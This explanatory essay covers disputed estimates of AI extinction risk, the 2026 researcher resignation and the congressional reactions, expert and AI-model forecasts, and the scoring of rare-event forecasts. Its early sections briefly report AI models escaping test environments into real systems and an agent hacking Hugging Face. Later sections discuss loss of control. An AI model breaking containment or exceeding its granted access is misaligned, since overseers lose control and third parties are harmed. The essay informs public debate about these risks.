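# Acting on Existential Risk While the Probability of Extinction Is Disputed

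## The question and how it reached politics

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have argued for years about whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and their probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. No track record can settle who is right, because human extinction has no precedent and nobody would be left afterward to check the forecasts. In September 2026 the argument reached the United States Congress, where the question became whether a democracy must settle how likely a catastrophe is before it acts to prevent one.

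### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

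His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but not fake, and said that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race cuts corners.

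Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to a BBC News report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low" and did not spell out how future ones might attack humanity. Much of the coverage omitted these two details. Samuel Marks, a colleague writing in a personal capacity, said that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He wrote that they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise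 develop the technology first.

Little of this was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned of the danger since. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, was citing Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% months before the posts, as Kashmir Reader reported. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. But the posts followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that this timing may explain the reaction, or else the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" at the end of Hubinger's sentence.

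Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by the afternoon of 10 September Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views. Public television covered the story, Fox interviewed Coxon, and local stations ran headlines such as Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but the two deadlines were soon conflated. Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an essay that attacks the figure, quotes Hubinger correctly and a few lines later restates his estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

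Members of Congress responded within days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from laboratory staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was working on a much narrower bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Their bill addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) quotes Klobuchar as saying "we need to act now and not wait". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane,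 asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

Others rejected the warning. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Critics also suspected that the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Coxon replied that he had quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. That rules out the unvested equity as a motive, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

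### What the numbers mean

AI researchers call a figure like Hubinger's a *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. "More than 10% within the next decade" is an unusually clear example because it specifies both an event and a deadline, which many others do not. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly". Because definitions vary, two people's numbers can differ without any disagreement between them, or match even though they expect quite different futures.

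An existential risk differs from other disasters in that its harm would be permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but it would not count because the survivors could rebuild. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks Marks's phrase and asks what could be as bad as extinction. Under this definition, one kind of answer is a condition from which humanity never recovers, such as a lasting loss of control to machines, even if many people lived on under it. Benthall's complaint still has some force against speakers who use the phrase without naming any such condition.

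All these figures are subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly someone expects an event, whether or not data support them. A juror who says she is "90% sure" that a defendant is guilty is giving one. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Hinton, who offers an estimate himself, says that all such estimates are gut feelings. Numbers are still more precise than words. Someone who thinks the chance is one in three and someone who thinks it is one in a million can both agree that "AI could kill all humans". Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, began asking experts for definite forecasts with deadlines because their verbal predictions were too vague to hold them to account.

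A probability can also describe either randomness or ignorance. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the outcome is random, and no amount of study will improve on 50%. Once the coin has landed under the tosser's hand, the outcome is fixed, but an onlooker still says 50% because they don't know the result. Philosophers and statisticians call this second kind *epistemic uncertainty*. Shendruk makes a related point that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a hundred years of safety data, while the odds of extinction by AI have no comparable basis.

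Much of the public alarm came from hearing a statement of uncertainty as a frequency. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Heard as a frequency, that means one flight in ten crashes. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. Most people would still refuse to board if the 10% reflected only the engineers' ignorance about whether the design had a fatal flaw. But waiting is more valuable when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, because tests can find a design flaw but can't predict how a fair coin will land.

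The last concept is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies the same calculation to lives. Suppose that research lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With a little over eight billion people alive, that is 0.001 × 8 billion, or roughly eight million lives saved in expectation. The result does not depend on the starting probability, so a fall from 10% to 9.9% counts the same as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. It does depend on how much the research would lower the risk, which nobody has measured.

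Benthall similarly breaks risk down as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of what is exposed. If the exposure includes every human life until the Sun burns out, E becomes so large that even a tiny H yields an enormous product. A low probability therefore does not settle the argument for people who reason in expected values. Others distrust the reasoning for the same reason, especially when the hazard is simply "AI", a word Benthall finds too imprecise for the purpose.

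### Three questions in one debate

The September debate often treated three separate questions as one.

People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still want the same measure. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI for information about its agents' escapes and evasions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can want that information as much as Hubinger does. Disagreement about the odds is harder to set aside for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would mean giving up far more if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

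*Is public concern a sufficient ground for action?* Citizens would bear the risk and nobody asked for their consent, so government has a reason to heed their fears whatever the forecasts. Coxon's view that companies should not decide alone supports the same conclusion. But view counts measure attention, and people also look at what they find ridiculous. Opinion polls come closer to measuring concern, though that concern may not be about extinction. Axios points out that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. A politician who appeals to public worry about AI may therefore be drawing support from people who mainly want cheaper electricity.

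Commentators disagree about how officials should weigh estimates that nobody can check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argues that ignoring them would be reckless, because the people giving them see models that the public does not. Shendruk takes the opposite view. She writes that the number rests on the speaker's reputation, and she quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. Insiders do know more about what the newest models can do, but it is less clear how far that helps anyone predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built.

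Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Huamani reported that Sanders backed his call for a pause by pointing out that AI's own builders concede it could endanger humanity's future. Their belief is evidence about the danger, but it does not establish that a pause is the right response. Shendruk, by contrast, concludes from the weakness of the numbers that they distract from harms AI is already causing. Precautions could still be wise even if the numbers are worthless, since not knowing how dangerous something is can itself be a reason for care. Nor would accurate numbers establish that a particular bill is useful.

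### Two starting points

Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he claims no precision. The figure reflects several basic disputes about AI's future that he does not expect anyone to resolve until it is too late to change course. If he is right, a government that waits for the experts to agree has in practice decided to let development continue. Irving therefore wants a pause now. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

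This position becomes stronger when its holders add a claim about which mistake would be worse. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that too much regulation would be far less harmful than too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because it would hardly forget a technology with so much to offer. She compares the fear of a permanent stop to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. On this view, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for choosing the error that people can later undo.

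The opposing argument starts from the limits on governments' money, staff and legislative time. Anyone can describe a catastrophe, and if a large enough imagined loss justified action at any probability, officials would have no way to choose which catastrophes to act on. Harford writes that talk of AI doom has pushed nuclear war, terrorism, fascism, financial meltdown, climate change and pandemics out of view. In his view, the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are worrying about something else. Shendruk adds the harms that AI does now. One public database lists more than 1,600 incidents, from car accidents to fraud.

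People who reason this way may still think the danger is real. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepts that developers must eventually face existential risk but denies that it is the pressing problem, because AI firms are "not very close" to systems that could threaten humanity. This argument relies on a forecast, and it weakens as the systems improve. By September, Axios was describing dramatic leaps in autonomy and cyber capability within a single year. An essay in Noema offers a version that depends less on dates, proposing checkpoints, or red flags, that would show when a hypothetical risk has become pressing enough to take higher priority.

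Neither Irving nor Harford relies on a precise probability of extinction. Irving does not claim to have one, and Harford has doubts about p(doom) but counts preventing AI from killing everyone among the serious conversations worth having. They disagree largely about timing. Checkpoints help only if a red flag appears while governments can still respond, and Irving's case for acting now assumes that clarity will come too late. His argument also doesn't show which danger a government should take up first, because experts disagree about the odds of pandemics and nuclear war, which are on Harford's list, as well.

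## How far extinction estimates differ, and why

Irving's 50% is far below the highest estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20% for Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. All five work on AI or its dangers. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, says he isn't worried.

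Lists like this are a poor guide to expert opinion. Most people who publish a p(doom) are worried about the risk, and their figures change over time. Hinton once said "between 10% and 50%" and more recently, according to Harford, that 10% was "not unreasonable". Comparing estimates properly requires asking many people the same question at the same time.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to a summary Hadshar co-wrote with the institute. About half were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts, including specialists in AI and nuclear war. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

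The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates varied far more within each group than these medians suggest. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. A median describes such a group poorly because estimates of one in a thousand and one in a trillion both count only as "below 0.38%". Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

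Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and few participants changed their minds, even with a reward for persuading one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's next attempt, a closer discussion among 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed sharply. The "concerned" participants put the risk at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The institute had picked these people for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. But ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both sides had spent so long discussing it.

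### Surveys of AI researchers

Twenty-nine AI experts is a small group, and people who join a tournament about extinction may have unusual views on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, the researchers came from six venues, whereas the 2022 round reached about 700 people from two.

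One version of the question, which set no deadline, asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the result could accurately be reported as one in twenty or one in six. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used the same data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Across the different wordings Grace and colleagues used, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

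AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results much later. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers took part and that over half gave at least 10%. The increase from 2023, when the median was 5%, may be much smaller than a doubling, because just over half of the respondents to one of the 2023 wordings had already answered 10% or more. Alexander uses the survey mainly to counter the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, since most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. This is a good answer, though it doesn't establish that people who publish on machine learning can estimate the odds of extinction.

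Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result is harder to compare with the estimates above because it measures a policy preference, which a researcher could hold with a p(doom) of 2% or 50%.

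### Forecasts from 2026, by people and by machines

The 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, from the ninth round of a standing panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. It asked for separate forecasts under slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

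In September the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that reports the median answer of four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

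| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of a tenth of humanity | 1% | 5% | 10% |
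| Four AI models, September 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would be killed by 2100. That is not much higher than the 3% the 2022 experts gave for extinction, a far more extreme outcome. Experts may have grown less worried, but the two panels had different members, so the comparison can't separate a change of opinion from a change of membership. The AI models gave higher probabilities than the experts for both 2050 and 2100.

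Kauk put the 2023 survey question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each one five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher figures. Newer models gave answers that were closer together but no higher. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time.

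This is weak evidence that the true risk is 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that the figure probably echoes what people have already written, filtered through the companies' training. The 241 models' answers are therefore not 241 independent opinions. Someone who asks several chatbots for a p(doom) will get much the same number from each, and may mistake this for a consensus that human experts have never reached.

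### How the question changes the answer

The biggest reason estimates differ is that they define the disaster differently. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The same panel gave a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster.

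An intermediate definition can be just as confusing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to dangerous capabilities. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which sounds far more alarming than the panel's figures for 2030. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that respondents may have fixed on one of them. An expert thinking of a very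 expensive cyberattack and another thinking of mass death could give the same answer.

Estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. The 2022 AI experts thought extinction was 150 times more likely by 2100 than by 2030. Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" is therefore a much stronger claim than the same percentage with no deadline. It is also higher than the probability the 2026 experts gave for a lesser catastrophe by 2050, even when they assumed rapid progress.

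The hardest difference to spot is whether a forecaster has assumed that people will act to reduce the danger. The experts put 18 risks above 10% on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific protections. When Saeri and colleagues told the same experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, though all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

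Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the 2023 survey question to 89 people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Most of that difference may be due to who was asked rather than the added instruction. The Delphi study is better evidence because the same people answered under both assumptions.

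A low estimate can depend on governments acting to reduce the risk. Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. A legislator who cites such a forecast as a reason to pass no laws undermines the assumption that made it low. Estimates that assume no intervention can overstate the risk if someone presents them as plain predictions, since governments rarely do nothing for decades.

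### Why people disagree

Question wording can't explain all of the gap, because the superforecasters and AI experts of 2022 answered identical questions. Differences in values seem to play a small part. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On extinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about causal claims and forecasts, and rarely about what AI can do today.

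LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and accept roughly the same account of existing technology. They differ over how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as spam filters have, while Yampolskiy holds that there would be no second attempt after an existential failure. The method is limited because guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts, and because the software had to supply at least one unspoken premise for three quarters of the conclusions. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that their findings fit those of the institute's adversarial collaboration, where the participants also differed mostly over causes, forecasts and how they thought about intelligence and control.

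Different expectations about how fast AI will progress explain part of the divide. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Few superforecasters in 2022 expected human-level AI by the middle of the century, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to worry about extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median for a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 was 10%, far below Irving's 50% for the death of everyone.

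Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how far people trust a long theoretical argument. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the case for extinction relies on a series of claims, including that such systems will be built, that they will pursue goals of their own, and that nobody will be able to correct them. Yampolskiy's argument on the podcast is a chain of eight premises. If an argument has eight steps that must all hold, a person who gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 66%. With 80% for each step the result is 17%, and with 50% it is 0.4%, which is about the median superforecaster's estimate. People who differ moderately over each step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

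Sceptics tend to give such arguments little weight. They prefer to start from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the new one, and past technologies have not caused human extinction. They think an unprecedented claim needs more than a plausible story. The concerned side gives theory more weight and can fairly reply to the multiplication that an argument may cover only one of several routes to disaster, and each further route adds to the total probability. Sceptics rely on theory too. LeCun's optimism depends on predictions, for instance that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them. Past technologies also could not plan, so choosing them as the reference class assumes much of what is in dispute.

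Discussion affects newcomers' estimates, but it doesn't seem to bring informed people's views together. After a talk and Q&A by Soares at Harvard, 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove much, but informed participants in the tournament also mostly kept their original views. Koçak and colleagues conclude from this sort of stubbornness that finding the premise a debate depends on may help policymakers and bystanders even if it never reconciles the people arguing.

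### How listeners misread the numbers

Estimates lose their conditions when people repeat them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), like Shendruk's essay, applies Hubinger's ten-year figure to the period ending in 2030. It gives humans odds of "almost 90 per cent" of still existing by then. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%, and less if the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet. Specialists make similar mistakes. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its dashboard, it reported Amodei's 25% estimate for a very bad outcome as a 25% chance of human extinction.

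The format in which people answer also affects their estimates. During the 2022 tournament, the institute asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%, but when they answered in odds, with examples of very rare events to guide them, it was one in 30 million. Percentages seem to draw people toward whole numbers between 1 and 100, which are all too high for anyone who thinks the chance is tiny.

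Calling an estimate optimistic can mislead people about its size. In 2023 the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said that she had to stay an optimist and settled on about 15%. That sounds optimistic among people who give figures of 50% and 95%, but most other listeners would find a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe alarming. Khan's figure was three times the median that AI researchers gave in the same year and about 40 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, whereas a listener who remembered only the word "optimist" would have guessed that it was lower than both.

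## Whether the estimates can be tested

Nobody can wait to see who was right about extinction, so a forecaster who says 10% needs another way to persuade a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none currently exists. In their view, the existing estimates have too little support for governments to use them, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

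### Where a probability could come from

The most familiar way to support a probability is to point to past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

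Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these bears on whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a difference of degree. This matters because a poor reference class can still support a very wide range of probabilities, even if it can't support a single figure.

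A good enough theory can stand in for past cases when estimating a probability. Few real risks have such a theory, but asteroid impacts come close. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls as their energy rises. They extend that curve to impacts larger than any on record. Then they use data from nuclear weapons tests, plus a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The curve gives the frequency of impacts above that size. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites a figure of one in 10 million a year for an impact large enough to cause extinction, or roughly one in 100,000 per century.

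Plenty of data on small events is not enough by itself to support an estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to cover the whole human race. This gave a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The trend in the data holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension assumes that it holds over a further ten-millionfold range. A slight downward bend in the curve would cut the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. The slope also changed during the 50 years of the study because terrorists change their methods, whereas the physics of asteroid impacts stays the same.

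AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved existing systems, whereas the fear is about future ones. AI risk also has no natural baseline, unlike asteroid risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that asteroids arrive whatever people do, so researchers can estimate the risk without human action and then estimate how much a defence would help. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that, so it is hard to say what the risk would be "without safety measures".

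Some researchers have tried to supply a theory anyway. Several have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and add that computing power has no bearing on whether people would lose control. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) addresses extinction directly, classifying the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and using this taxonomy to roughly estimate p(doom). The taxonomy helps people find the step they disagree about, but people still have to judge how likely each kind of survival is, and those judgments determine the estimate.

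That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence and give the percentage no weight. However, most published risk figures do come from some method, and people have learned to trust risks stated as numbers. Shendruk similarly observes that Hubinger's 10% sounded scientific and lent authority to his claim. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) traces this habit to the 1970s, when charts and simulations from a computer model called World3 gave warnings about overpopulation an "illusory objectivity".

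This is partly a complaint about audiences, and forecasters who openly call their numbers guesses, as Hinton and Irving do, claim less authority for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts. They found almost no quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wiped out humanity.

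### Scoring forecasters on rare events

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still have earned trust by being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records work well for judging geopolitical forecasts, but argue that track records fail for extinction forecasts, partly because of how forecasts are scored.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Under both rules, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The table gives the penalties for two people who forecast the same unlikely event.

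| Forecast | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

If the true chance of an event is one in a thousand, a forecaster who says 1% will almost always score only slightly worse than one who says 0.1%. Someone could therefore exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and still get the better overall score by forecasting elections slightly better. The logarithmic score is much harsher on the opposite error, and gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

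Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G, both of which know the exact probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it never goes below 1%, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is therefore more accurate, but according to their essay, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating remote risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

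The arithmetic is sound for the case they describe, and if anything the figures are too low. They work in orders of magnitude, and including the constants they leave out gives about two billion and two trillion. But in their case F and G forecast different sets of events. Each forecaster's average then depends heavily on which questions came up and how they turned out, and this luck has a much larger effect than a difference in skill that affects only one question in a hundred.

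Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, which cancels most of the luck. When the true probability is above 1%, F and G give the same answer and get the same penalty, so 99 questions in 100 don't affect the comparison. For an event with a smaller true probability *p*, G's expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score is approximately *p* ln(*p*/0.01) + 0.01 − *p*. Averaged over every *p* from 0 to 0.01, the extra penalty is 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

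After *n* of these rare-event questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025*n* and its standard deviation is 0.05√*n*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead equals 1.645 standard deviations. That requires √*n* = 1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025, or about 33, so *n* is about 1,080. If only one question in a hundred concerns events this rare, the tournament needs about 108,000 questions. The same calculation for the Brier score gives slightly smaller numbers.

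| How F and G are compared | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's figures | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row is rough, because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, and one more or one fewer would change the result. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same war provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Even so, the habit is detectable. Answering a thousand rare-event questions would be a lot of work for people (the 2022 tournament had 172 questions of all kinds), but AI models can answer thousands.

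Exaggerated forecasts are easier to catch when the stated probabilities are higher. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts look suspect, because the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% were right. Forecasts of 10% would look equally suspect after about 30 such events, and forecasts of one in 10,000 after about 30,000. At that last level, Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism is close to the truth in practice. Most estimates in the political debate are 1% or more, where the test is easiest.

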